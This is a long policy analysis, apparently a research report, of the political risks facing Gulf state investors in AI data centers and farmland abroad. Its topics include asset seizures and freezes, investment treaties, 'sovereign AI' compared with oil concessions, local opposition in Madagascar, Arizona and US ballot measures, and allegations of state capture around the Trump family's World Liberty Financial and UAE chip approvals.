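For an Emirati-owned data center in the United States, *u* is high. Aligned's managers and staff are American, its tenants commonly own the chips, and the suppliers of almost everything else are nearby. Without MGX as an owner, the company could probably run much as before. Washington would have less to seize than in the example, since MGX and its partners own mainly the structures, but it could use nearly all of what it took.

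MGX is protected by what the United States would lose if it seized the company's assets. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, which would cancel most of the gain. Seizure would also put at risk the rest of the investment that the UAE has promised and frighten other foreign owners. The study of oil nationalisations also suggests that the United States is less likely to seize assets, because it found seizure less likely where leaders faced similar constraints.

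Partners can further discourage a host government from harming an investor. Eden and colleagues describe how Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971. The American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation. Its rival Anaconda had no domestic allies and at first received nothing. MGX bought Aligned together with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, so an American president who damaged the company would also hurt American shareholders.

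Rich countries sometimes act against foreign owners. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power over important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished most of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November. The Netherlands could take control of the company but not of its supply chain, so its *u* was lower than it had seemed. The UAE controls no comparable step in the American supply chain.

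### Frozen assets

A government can also deprive a foreign owner of an asset without taking possession of it. In a freeze, the owner keeps its title but can't sell the asset, move it or collect the income. The formula for seizure doesn't cover freezes, because the host gains leverage but can't use the asset.

Three states have learned how quickly the United States can do this:

- In November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets, which came to about $12 billion. Iran recovered part of the money under the agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981.
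- In February 2011, President Barack Obama froze the Libyan government's assets as Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters. More than $30 billion lay within American reach, much of it belonging to Libya's sovereign wealth fund.
- In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of it was in the European Union.

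The American freezes rested on a 1977 law that lets the president block foreign property after declaring a national emergency, without prior court approval. Strong institutions therefore protect investors better against a government that wants money than against one acting on security grounds under its own laws. A freeze can also become a seizure, as it did in 2003, when President George W. Bush confiscated about $1.7 billion of Iraqi money that had been frozen since 1990 and spent it on Iraq's reconstruction.

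All three states were in open conflict with Washington or under heavy international condemnation, whereas the UAE is a defense partner, so a freeze of MGX's holdings is unlikely while relations stay close. But the United States would lose little computing power by imposing one, because Aligned's tenants could keep using the buildings while the rent due to Abu Dhabi accumulated in a blocked account. An American data center would keep running without its Emirati shareholder, unlike Iran's oil, which stopped flowing when the country lost its British managers.

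### Treaties, arbitration and insurance

Anglo-Iranian could not itself take Iran to the International Court of Justice, and the British government could not do so on its behalf without a suitable treaty. Under modern investment treaties, each government promises the other's investors fair treatment and compensation if their property is seized, and an investor can bring its own claim before international arbitrators. An investor that wins can pursue the losing state's property in other countries.

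As with farm leases, such a claim produces money, usually late. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007. In 2019 arbitrators ordered it to pay the company about $8.7 billion, which ConocoPhillips has been trying to collect ever since. A treaty therefore adds to *P*, but much less if the host doubts it will ever have to pay.

MGX had no investment treaty to protect it when it agreed to buy Aligned in October 2025, because the United States and the UAE had not concluded one. It relies on American courts and any terms it negotiated with its partners. American companies in Abu Dhabi also lack treaty protection and depend on the arbitration clauses in their contracts and their government's influence. France signed an investment treaty with the UAE in 1991, so the campus at Fouju may have more formal protection than any of MGX's American holdings.

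Treaties can have a drawback for poorer hosts. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, accept that a treaty can solve the hold-up problem by stopping the host from changing a deal. But they show how a few poor countries that sign to draw investment away from their neighbors could push all the others into signing, leaving every country with less freedom and none with an advantage. They also expect conflict over the terms to grow as a host develops, because it needs the foreign company's skills less. Kenya could reach that point much sooner with a data center than with an oil field, if its engineers can learn to run the center and it has a choice of chip suppliers.

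Political-risk insurance pays an investor after a seizure, a war or a ban on taking money out of the country, but like arbitration, it doesn't give the investing state its machines back. Private insurers sell it, and so do public bodies such as the World Bank's guarantee agency, MIGA. A public insurer can also deter a seizure, since a government that forces MIGA to pay out has a dispute with the World Bank, which may be one of its main lenders. But MIGA only insures investments in developing countries, so it could cover a project in Kenya but not one in Texas.

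### "Sovereign AI" and the oil concessions

Companies such as Nvidia now sell governments "sovereign AI", systems that run inside a country and are supposed to be under its control. Yew and colleagues compare these sales with the oil concessions, using Nvidia's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to December 2025, material from the large cloud companies, and histories of Aramco and Anglo-Persian.

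Their most useful evidence comes from after nationalisation, when oil states owned the fields but still depended on foreign expertise. Local staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad. British oil companies ran training programs to make workers more productive, but did not prepare them to run the industry, which kept *u*, as defined above, low.

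Yew and colleagues see the same danger in training programs for AI developers. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India and is teaching Saudi government and university engineers, largely with its own tools. One set of these tools is free to try, but a licence to use it in a working service starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a site with 100,000 chips would owe $450 million a year. A country whose engineers know only these tools would find it hard to switch suppliers even if it owned every building and chip.

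Formal control can be of little use without information. Anglo-Persian calculated Iran's royalties with complicated formulas that kept awkward questions from being raised. The contracts that replaced concessions in the 1970s gave oil states more formal authority, but many still could not examine what the companies were doing. A government that hosts a foreign cloud may likewise own the site but be unable to see how much of its capacity serves local users.

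Yew and colleagues admit the comparison's main limitation, which is that AI companies bring their resource with them. But they add that this seemingly generous offer can hide what the companies take out, such as data, cheap power and labor. Yew and colleagues don't try to judge whether joining a sovereign AI project is worthwhile for a country.

The evidence for the comparison also comes mainly from company advertising. Aramco and Nvidia both use the word "partnership", but similar language doesn't prove similar control, and the contracts would be a better test. The comparison also leaves out that the Gulf buyers are rich and own large parts of the projects, which was not true of Persia in 1901.

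Yew and colleagues propose measuring how much skill a supplier passes on, a remedy Saudi Arabia has experience with. After its nationalisation, Aramco began to score suppliers on how many Saudis they train, the wages they pay them and how much research they do in the kingdom. HUMAIN could score its chip suppliers in the same way, but it would also need to count how many of its own engineers can run a large cluster with a different supplier's chips and software.

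## Local opposition and changes of government

Local people or political opponents can defeat a foreign investment that the national government has approved. Opposition usually builds when a project takes land, water or electricity from one district while most of the benefit goes elsewhere, as taxes to the capital and as grain or computing time to users abroad. Residents organise, and a politician takes up their complaint. The foreign owner is an easy target because it cannot vote. If that politician wins office, the new government may cancel the deal or add conditions.

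This can happen before the investor has built anything, whereas the obsolescing bargain begins only once its money is sunk.

### Daewoo in Madagascar

In 2008 the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics planned to lease 1.3 million hectares in Madagascar, roughly half the island's arable land, for 99 years. The company would grow maize and palm oil there, mostly for South Korea. When the plan became public that November, Daewoo said it would pay no rent but would bring jobs and roads. The government said it had signed no final lease and had only allowed Daewoo to look for land.

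In December 2008, President Marc Ravalomanana closed a television station owned by Andry Rajoelina, the mayor of the capital. Rajoelina led mass protests and used the Daewoo plan against the president. This was effective because many Malagasy regard the land as their ancestors'. In February 2009, the presidential guard killed more than two dozen protesters. Part of the army changed sides, and Ravalomanana resigned in March. Rajoelina took power and cancelled the deal within days.

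The lessee was a company, Daewoo Logistics, and not the South Korean government, so state ownership had little to do with the opposition. Foreign ownership did matter, but a Malagasy company asking for half the country's arable land would have met resistance too. The lease was only one of several grievances against Ravalomanana, so it probably didn't bring him down by itself. Daewoo Logistics sought protection from its creditors later in 2009 and might never have farmed the land anyway.

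### Fondomonte in Arizona

Fondomonte grows alfalfa in western Arizona to feed dairy cattle in the Middle East. It belongs to Almarai, a publicly traded Saudi dairy company in which the Saudi state's Public Investment Fund has a minority stake.

Fondomonte owned some of its land and leased some from the state of Arizona for about $25 an acre a year. It could pump as much groundwater as it wanted, because Arizona did not limit pumping in most rural areas. In 2022 Arizonans elected a new governor, Katie Hobbs, and a new attorney general, Kris Mayes. Hobbs ended one lease in October 2023, saying the company had broken its terms, and declined to renew three others.

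Mayes then sued Fondomonte in December 2024 over its groundwater pumping on land the company owns. She alleged that the pumping was a public nuisance that had dried up wells and made the ground sink in the Ranegras Plain Basin. Fondomonte does more than 80% of the pumping there, according to Courthouse News Service's *Megafarm can’t stop excessive groundwater pumping lawsuit in Arizona* (2026).

In January 2026 the state's water department brought the basin under management, a step towards regulating everyone who pumps from it. Fondomonte argued that the department, not a court, should set any limits (Riley, 2026, *Judge to rule on Fondomonte’s groundwater use as public nuisance case unfolds*). On 12 May the judge refused to halt the lawsuit (Arizona Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Mayes Wins Ruling to Keep Public Nuisance Lawsuit Against Fondomonte*), but he told both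 sides to follow the department's timetable (Riley, 2026, *Judge rules public nuisance case against Fondomonte can move forward*). He did not decide whether the pumping is a nuisance.

Mayes has made Saudi ownership part of her case to the public. In a statement from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, she objected to the county's groundwater leaving "to be sent to Saudi Arabia as alfalfa". But the pumping would dry up neighbors' wells just the same if the alfalfa stayed in the United States.

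Attorney General Mayes's dealings with Riverview, a Minnesota dairy company, suggest that heavy pumping would have caused trouble even without a foreign owner. In January 2026 Riverview agreed to pay $11 million, partly to drill deeper wells for residents of another Arizona county, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Highlights Success of Groundwater Agreement with Riverview Dairy*. Arizona ranchers and cities also tried to join the Fondomonte case because they feared a ruling would affect their own pumping, but a judge refused to let them. The lawsuit concerns water, though Saudi ownership made Fondomonte a better campaign issue and may help explain why Hobbs acted against its leases.

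The case also shows that owning land protects an investor from only some kinds of interference. Arizona had no lease to end on the land Fondomonte owned, but it could still seek to restrict water use there. Aligned likewise owns its buildings but depends on others for power, water and permission to expand.

### DP World and the American ports

In early 2006 DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, agreed to buy the British company P&O, which ran terminals at six major American ports. CFIUS, the US investment-screening committee, approved the purchase in January. Opponents objected mainly to DP World's ownership by a foreign state.

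Members of Congress from both parties objected once the deal became widely known. They pointed out that two of the September 11 hijackers had come from the UAE and that some of the money for the attacks had passed through it. President George W. Bush threatened to veto any law blocking the purchase and noted that port security would stay with American agencies. On 8 March a House committee voted 62 to 2 to stop the deal. The next day DP World promised to give up the American terminals. It later sold them to a unit of the American insurer AIG and kept the rest of P&O.

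The deal would have used no extra land or water, and the terminals already had a foreign owner. State ownership alone can't explain the reaction either, since a shipping company controlled by Temasek, Singapore's state investor, ran terminals on the American west coast. Congress objected to this particular state, less than five years after the September 11 attacks and months before an election. The following year, Congress tightened the law on screening foreign investment.

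MGX completed its purchase of Aligned in 2026 without a comparable revolt in Congress, although Abu Dhabi and Dubai are both part of the UAE. Opposition may still grow, because Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Democratic Senate staff had already published a report attacking the administration's dealings with the UAE.

### American opinion and the November ballots

Americans oppose data centers near their homes by a wide margin, though the margin depends on the question asked. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed in March 2026, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Gallup asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" and offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose (Gallup, 2026).

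The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey question on whether people would oppose, support, or neither oppose nor support new data centers in their area.

| Poll in 2026 | Neutral answer offered | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | No | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Yes | 49% | 21% |
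| Annenberg, June–July | Yes | 61% | 14% |

Gallup's and Annenberg's results differed by 22 points in the spring, probably largely because many people chose the neutral answer when it was offered. Gallup also mentioned AI, which may have put some people off. The 12-point rise between Annenberg's two surveys is better evidence of a change in opinion, because the same pollster conducted both.

The gap between opponents and supporters is smaller still in a poll that compared data centers with nine other kinds of local development. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) found that 46% opposed data centers and 26% favored them, which still put them last by a wide margin.

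Annenberg's results suggest that people object mainly to the data centers themselves rather than to AI. People's views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed while opposition to local data centers rose, and frequent users of AI opposed them almost as often as people who never used it. Half the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned resource use, naming water and energy equally often. Others mentioned pollution, traffic and higher utility bills. Foreign ownership was not among the main reasons Gallup reported.

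On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 in favor. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

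The score overstates national opposition, because such measures usually reach the ballot in places where a project has already caused a dispute. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. But binding measures can stop a project regardless of the federal government's position. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 20 megawatts, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Aligned's average campus, at about 125 megawatts, would need a vote there.

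Opponents blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a count cited by Fortune (2026). Some of these may still go ahead. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it.

Local opposition can make a project more expensive even when it doesn't stop it. President Trump has urged towns to accept data centers but "make them pay your community", ABC News reported in *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Technology companies have offered to take fewer tax breaks and give host communities more money.

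### Whether sovereign ownership is the complaint

Foreign state ownership does not appear to have been the deciding issue in any dispute over an American data center. Minneapolis came close to such a dispute. In May 2026 Core42, a unit of Abu Dhabi's G42, became the main tenant of a downtown data center, taking 20 megawatts (Bloomberg Law, *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center*, 2026). Two weeks later the city council halted new data centers for six months. But it exempted downtown sites with less than 350,000 square feet of new space, and a council member justified the halt by citing the need to regulate big technology companies (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council imposes six-month halt on data centers*, 2026).

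Arkansas restricts foreign ownership of farmland and of cryptocurrency mines, which, like data centers, are halls full of computers. These laws led to an investigation of Jones Eagle, a private cryptocurrency-mining company whose owner is an American citizen. In December 2024 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the laws against the company (Viguet, 2024), finding that they probably conflicted with federal law on foreign investment. An appeals court heard the state's case in January 2026, according to KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership* (2026).

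If the judge's reasoning holds, an American town that dislikes an Emirati owner will have a much stronger legal position complaining about noise or water than about ownership. The lack of disputes over ownership therefore doesn't show that residents don't care about it. They may also not know who the owner is, since Aligned kept its American name and managers after the takeover.

Critics in Canada have objected to the UAE as an investor. The UAE promised in November 2025 to invest C$70 billion in Canada, and the Western Standard reported persistent questions about its alleged role in ethnic violence in Sudan. The UAE denies arming the militia accused of that violence. Critics objected to the whole pledge rather than a particular data center, though a Canadian minister had told The National (2025) that sovereign wealth funds were already investing in Canada's data centers.

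American supporters of data centers have also alleged foreign influence. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who backs a $100 billion project in Utah, claimed that Chinese entities fund groups opposed to such projects. Experts told Fortune (2026) that little evidence supported this and that the opposition was organic.

### Projects in France, Italy and Kenya

MGX's French campus at Fouju has its permits and an agreed grid connection, so it has passed the stage at which local opponents usually stop a project. Residents also have less reason to fear that the campus will leave them short of electricity, because France exports large amounts of it.

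President Emmanuel Macron, who championed the project, can't stand in the election due in April 2027. A successor could withdraw political support, but would find it much harder to revoke permits once construction has started. The second French site has no such protection, because the partners announced it before choosing a location.

The Milan campus still faces most of these hurdles. Eni, the Italian energy company, proposes to power it with gas and capture the carbon dioxide. That would draw less power from the grid, but a gas plant can also provoke local objections. Water could become an issue too, because the surrounding Po valley had a severe drought in 2022. How much water a data center needs depends largely on whether its cooling system evaporates water continually or circulates the same water in a closed loop.

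Kenya looks more like the farmland cases. The backers of the geothermal data center at Olkaria hoped it would eventually reach one gigawatt, around 40% of the country's peak electricity demand. Olkaria is close to Lake Naivasha, whose water supplies towns and flower farms. In 2014 Kenya's state-controlled power company moved Maasai families to make way for an earlier geothermal plant. The families complained to the World Bank, which had helped pay for the plant, and the bank's inspectors found that the bank had broken some of its own rules. No foreign state owned that plant, so a land dispute could arise at Olkaria even without an Emirati owner.

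But the data center would mainly serve East Africa, so a Kenyan politician would find it harder than Rajoelina did to argue that foreigners were taking everything. Kenya votes in August 2027, and Italy must hold an election by the end of that year.

### Whether opposition in America helps the Gulf

If Americans refuse to host data centers, the capacity may move to the Gulf, where governments don't put such projects to a local vote. The Gulf states would then gain from the opposition even if it damaged their American investments.

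Jesse Marks argued for such a shift in his September 2026 AGSI analysis. AI companies need far more capacity, and OpenAI alone has announced plans with two chip suppliers for at least 20 gigawatts. Local opposition is growing, and the grid can't expand quickly. In 2023 the United States imported 71% of the large transformers it needed, and new White House restrictions on foreign equipment may make the shortage worse. Data centers in orbit or under the sea can't provide enough capacity soon, so companies are looking abroad.

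CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* makes a similar argument and calls Saudi Arabia and the UAE "increasingly indispensable". In *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, Martin (2026) reports that the Saudi company DataVolt is hurrying to finish a $1 billion data center at NEOM, the kingdom's planned city on the Red Sea, and wants to sell the center's computing power abroad.

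Marks gives good reasons why companies would look abroad, but a developer that loses a vote in Ohio can first try another county or state. The Gulf has problems too. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for its five-gigawatt campus because the Iran war had raised doubts about how and where to build it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Any computing capacity that moves there will still need chips that the US government can withhold.

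American opposition to new data centers can help or hurt Gulf investors' holdings in the United States. If new sites become hard to build, finished ones become scarcer and their owners can charge more rent, which would help MGX as an owner of Aligned. But much of Aligned's 6.4 gigawatts is only planned. By the summer of 2026, New York and Texas had both paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. A long pause in Texas could hurt both Aligned and Vantage, which are building there. The UAE could also find it harder to keep its 2025 promise to match its data centers at home with new American ones.

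The US government may also try to stop the shift. On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries and singled out a project in Finland. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate or starting date and admitted he had not yet told his officials. The tax might not apply to an American company that rents capacity from a Gulf owner, as OpenAI plans to do at G42's Stargate UAE. If it didn't, American companies would have a reason to rent from Gulf states instead of building there themselves.

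## Influence over host governments

A state-backed investor can offer a host country's officials more than most other investors can, because it can combine money with diplomacy. Most methods of winning officials over are legal, and ordinary persuasion differs from state capture mainly in who benefits.

### What counts as state capture

World Bank researchers developed the idea of state capture to describe post-communist countries in the 1990s. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, used a survey of firms in about 20 of these countries and defined state capture as shaping laws and regulations by paying officials privately. They used "influence" for firms that shape the same rules without paying, through their size or ties to the state, and "administrative corruption" for firms that pay officials to bend existing rules.

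Large old firms usually had influence already. Newer firms were more likely to pay for it, partly because the state did not protect their property and contracts. Paying helped the firms that did it but hurt everyone else.

The original research on state capture looked at private firms. Many scholars now also count state actors as possible captors, according to R4D's *State Capture Matters*, a summary of Kaufmann's later work. An Emirati state company that bought favorable rules in another country would fit this wider definition.

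Lobbying means arguing for a rule, usually through paid advocates. People who lobby Washington for foreign governments generally have to register. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, the UAE lobbied for years for faster screening of its investments. Lobbying counts as capture only if officials gain privately. Diplomacy can be much rougher, since governments threaten each other with sanctions and withhold goods, but officials do this in what they see as their country's interest.

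In an honest bargain between states, each government gives something up and the public benefits. If Abu Dhabi finances a data center in Ohio in return for chips, Ohio gets tax revenue and construction work. But if it buys half a company from the president's family, the money goes to the family. A government could do both at once, and the resulting chip policy might look the same as if it had done only one.

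### Why land investors went to countries with weak land rights

Farmland investors often chose countries where officials could give away land that other people were using. In *What Drives the Global "Land Rush"?*, Arezki, Deininger and Selod (2015) counted land deals between pairs of countries and fitted a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade or invest with each other from each country's characteristics and the distance between them. They added measures of how much suitable, thinly populated land each host had, how good its business climate was, and how secure its land users' rights were.

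Suitable land attracted farmland investors. The business climate made no significant difference, although it usually matters for foreign investment. Weak land governance and insecure rights for existing users made a country more attractive.

One explanation is that an investor in such a country needs only the government's agreement and can ignore the farmers. That makes land cheap and quick to obtain, and it gives officials something valuable to hand out. But the study did not measure payments to officials, so it shows only that investors went where officials would be easy to capture, not that they captured any. Its count may also include projects that investors announced but never started, as most counts from those years did.

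*The Globalization of Farmland* (Arezki, Bogmans and Selod, 2018) found that the pattern of deals was more consistent with investors wanting to send crops home than to sell them on world markets. Few of those crops reached the Gulf, so local people could lose their land to a food-security plan that produced hardly any food.

### Gambella

In Ethiopia, land belongs by law to the state and the people, so farmers can use it but can't sell it or stop the government from leasing it to others. That made it easy for the government to lease land in Gambella cheaply to Saudi Star, whose owner, Mohammed Al Amoudi, had long been close to the ruling party.

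At about the same time, the government was moving rural people in Gambella into new villages. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2012, after more than 100 interviews, that the government was forcing about 70,000 people to move, often to places without enough food or farmland. Villagers said officials had told them that investors would get their land, and former local officials confirmed this. The government replied that the moves were voluntary, brought people closer to schools and clinics, and had nothing to do with the leases. Saudi Star denied displacing anyone. In April 2012 gunmen attacked its compound and killed at least five workers.

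Refugees from the Anuak, one of Gambella's main peoples, complained to the World Bank, which was helping to pay for local services there. The bank's inspectors found that its program and the resettlement were linked in practice, and that the bank had not dealt properly with the risks. They did not investigate whether officials had used force.

A later Ethiopian government inquiry found that investors had farmed only a small part of the land leased in Gambella. Some had misused loans from the state development bank. Many were Ethiopians rather than foreigners, and local critics complained that a large share came from Tigray, whose party dominated the government. So people with connections got land and credit, while residents lost fields and grazing land.

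None of this shows that Saudi Star paid officials for its lease. Al Amoudi's closeness to the ruling party looks like what Hellman and his colleagues call influence, which doesn't involve such payments. The difference would not have helped the villagers, because they had no independent court to hear their case and few journalists could reach them.

### The payments to World Liberty Financial

The main allegation of capture in the computing deals concerns the United States. In autumn 2024, Donald Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial with the property developer Steve Witkoff and Witkoff's sons. Trump then made Witkoff his envoy to the Middle East. Two entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, later did business with World Liberty.

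| Date | Event | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Witkoff meets Sheikh Tahnoon in the UAE; two companies named Aryam Investment 1 are registered soon afterwards | Press reports |
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million | Press report a year later; World Liberty confirmed the sale |
| March 2025 | MGX announces a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance | Public announcement |
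| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty says MGX will pay Binance in USD1, World Liberty's digital coin | Public announcement |
| 15 May 2025 | Trump announces the AI agreement with the UAE | Public announcement |
| 19 November 2025 | Washington approves up to 35,000 advanced chips for G42 | Public announcement |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals Aryam's stake | Press report |
| 10 July 2026 | Washington lets G42 buy chips without a licence for a limited time | Public announcement |

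The $500 million paid for shares. Half was due immediately, and about $187 million of that went to Trump family entities and $31 million to Witkoff entities, according to the Journal. House Oversight Democrats (2026) add that the deal gave G42's chief executive and general counsel two of the five seats on World Liberty's board.

MGX paid Binance $2 billion in USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. MGX bought the coins with dollars, and World Liberty could invest those dollars and keep the interest until someone redeemed the coins. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would earn $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family. The family did not receive the $2 billion itself. The deal also made the new coin look much more successful by raising its total value in circulation from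 $127 million to over $2.1 billion.

Critics often overstate what the UAE received. House Oversight Democrats wrote that in May 2025 Trump approved the export of 500,000 chips to the country, but that number comes only from Reuters' unnamed sources. The approval for the Emirati company G42 that November covered about 35,000 chips, though the July 2026 rule has lifted that limit for now.

### What the company and the White House answer

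World Liberty does not dispute the sale. Its spokesperson told Fortune that any link to chip policy was "100% false" and that a private American company raising capital should not face a special standard (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The White House said there were no conflicts of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict in late November 2026.

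Trump said in February 2026 that he had not known about the investment and that his sons were handling the business, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. If so, he could not have traded chips for the payment in May 2025, but an exchange could still have involved someone else who knew about the payment and had a say in policy, such as Witkoff.

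The trust is a weaker answer because the president still profits from what it holds. Senator Elizabeth Warren put Trump's gain from the deal at $263 million in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). Her figure is plausible. House Oversight Democrats say the president personally owns 70% of one of the Trump entities that received part of the payment. If those entities received as much from the second half of the payment as from the first, they got about $374 million in total, and 70% of that is roughly $262 million.

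Binance's chief executive has said that MGX decided to pay in USD1. MGX may have had commercial reasons, since stablecoin transfers are fast and it could expect to get full value for each coin. But speed alone doesn't explain why it chose a coin only a few weeks old when other stablecoins had longer records and far more users.

The price of the shares is also hard to judge. The $500 million paid for 49% valued World Liberty at about $1 billion, when its only product was a cryptocurrency. The company eventually sold $550 million of that currency to investors, which suggests the business had some value. However, the Trump family reportedly kept 75% of the company's profits from its tokens, so a 49% shareholder could expect much less than 49% of that income. An investor might still have paid for the Trump name. When a buyer also needs the president's approval for chips, the name's commercial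 value is very hard to separate from its political value.

### What the inquiries have found

No inquiry has publicly established that one deal was payment for the other. The New York Times interviewed more than 75 people for its September 2025 investigation, according to Common Dreams. The Times article, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*, called the coincidence of the two deals extraordinary but found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The Times did not yet know about the sale of the 49% stake.

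In February 2026, House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate the chip approvals. Representative Ro Khanna sent the allegations to the federal prosecutor in Delaware, where one of the Aryam companies was registered. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) relied on the Journal's reporting and contained no new evidence of an exchange.

Khanna also cited the Constitution's ban on emoluments, which forbids federal officeholders to accept payments from a foreign state without Congress's consent. Anyone bringing a claim under this clause would not have to prove that the payer received anything in return, but would have to show that Aryam's money came from a foreign state. Sheikh Tahnoon could argue that he invested privately. Such lawsuits during Trump's first term ended without a final ruling on his conduct because he left office.

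A shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, brought a new case on 22 October 2026. The plaintiff sued on Circle's behalf, arguing that the Emirati deals broke the emoluments ban and harmed the company's business, according to the Chinese-language FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). The plaintiff seeks damages and the disclosure of any other foreign cryptocurrency payments to Trump. World Liberty says it follows all American laws, according to Henderson's *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (2026).

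The congressional inquiries have been weak partly because Democrats, in the minority, could not force anyone to produce documents. They take control of Congress in January 2027. Representative Jamie Raskin will chair the House Judiciary Committee, which will be able to issue subpoenas. He has made bribery and financial corruption a priority, according to Swenson (2026), in *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*.

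### What would show an exchange

The order of events is a poor test of influence because an administration makes thousands of decisions, and a critic can always pick the ones that helped a particular investor. Several of the ten decisions on the Senate staff's list likely had other causes. Trump dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for every country. Regulators dropped their case against Binance, but they had already dropped one against Coinbase, an American exchange with no part in the MGX deal. Cerebras resolved its security review after G42 gave up its voting rights.

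Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN received approval for the same number of chips as the UAE's G42 on the same day, and no Saudi stake in World Liberty has come to light. This suggests that a Gulf state could get chips without buying such a stake. But the comparison is rough, because Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had put $2 billion into a firm run by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. In July 2026, the UAE received much better terms than Saudi Arabia, after supporting the American campaign against Iran.

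Better evidence would come from inside the government. House Oversight Democrats asked the inspector general whether the White House or the Commerce Department had made the decision, whether career staff had objected, and whether other departments had seen the licence applications in time. If political appointees overruled the experts only for G42, that would count against the administration. In a letter, Warren cites reported warnings from Commerce staff about the licence-free access (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But a president can also overrule cautious officials for diplomatic reasons, so an irregular process alone wouldn't prove a corrupt motive.

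Messages that made the chip approvals conditional on the payment would be the strongest proof. Testimony from someone who took part in both negotiations would also help, especially if it matched the dates of the payments. A policy paper from before January 2025 that recommended the same approvals would support the administration's denial.

Even if the money mattered, there may be no messages showing an explicit exchange. Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump at the White House when the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials who knew that Tahnoon, the UAE's main negotiator, was also a business partner of the president's family might favor him without being asked.

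### How Washington changed Abu Dhabi's policy

Washington has also influenced Abu Dhabi, and the effects there are easier to trace. G42 built much of its early infrastructure with the Chinese company Huawei, and American intelligence officials worried that advanced chips in its data centers might serve China's military. In late 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company was removing Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 G42's investment fund said it had sold its shares in Chinese companies. Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 that April, with security assurances that both governments had helped to negotiate.

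American pressure best explains this change. G42 had worked with Chinese suppliers for years and had no obvious commercial reason to discard equipment that worked. It said openly that it was choosing between two camps, and the American camp had the better chips.

G42's break with China left Abu Dhabi's financial ties to the country largely in place, because by July 2024 Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the fund that held G42's Chinese investments. Removing Huawei's machines does reduce the risk that American technology leaks from a data center, whoever owns those investments. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite reporting that G42 was trying to hide its ties to Beijing.

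This was coercive diplomacy rather than capture, since there is no sign that Emirati officials received private payments for changing suppliers. The American government had a public reason, but American companies also profited. Nvidia gained a customer that would otherwise have bought more Chinese equipment, and Microsoft gained its stake in G42.

G42 now has some influence over how Washington monitors it. In February 2026 it announced a framework for tracking the use of American chips as part of Pax Silica, a State Department program to secure AI supply chains. The Senate staff object that this lets G42 help write the standards that determine its own access to chips. Regulators often use a company's technical knowledge because the company knows its machines best. But the checks could be easy for G42 to pass, so outside testing of the system is important.

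### Whether courts and a free press prevent capture

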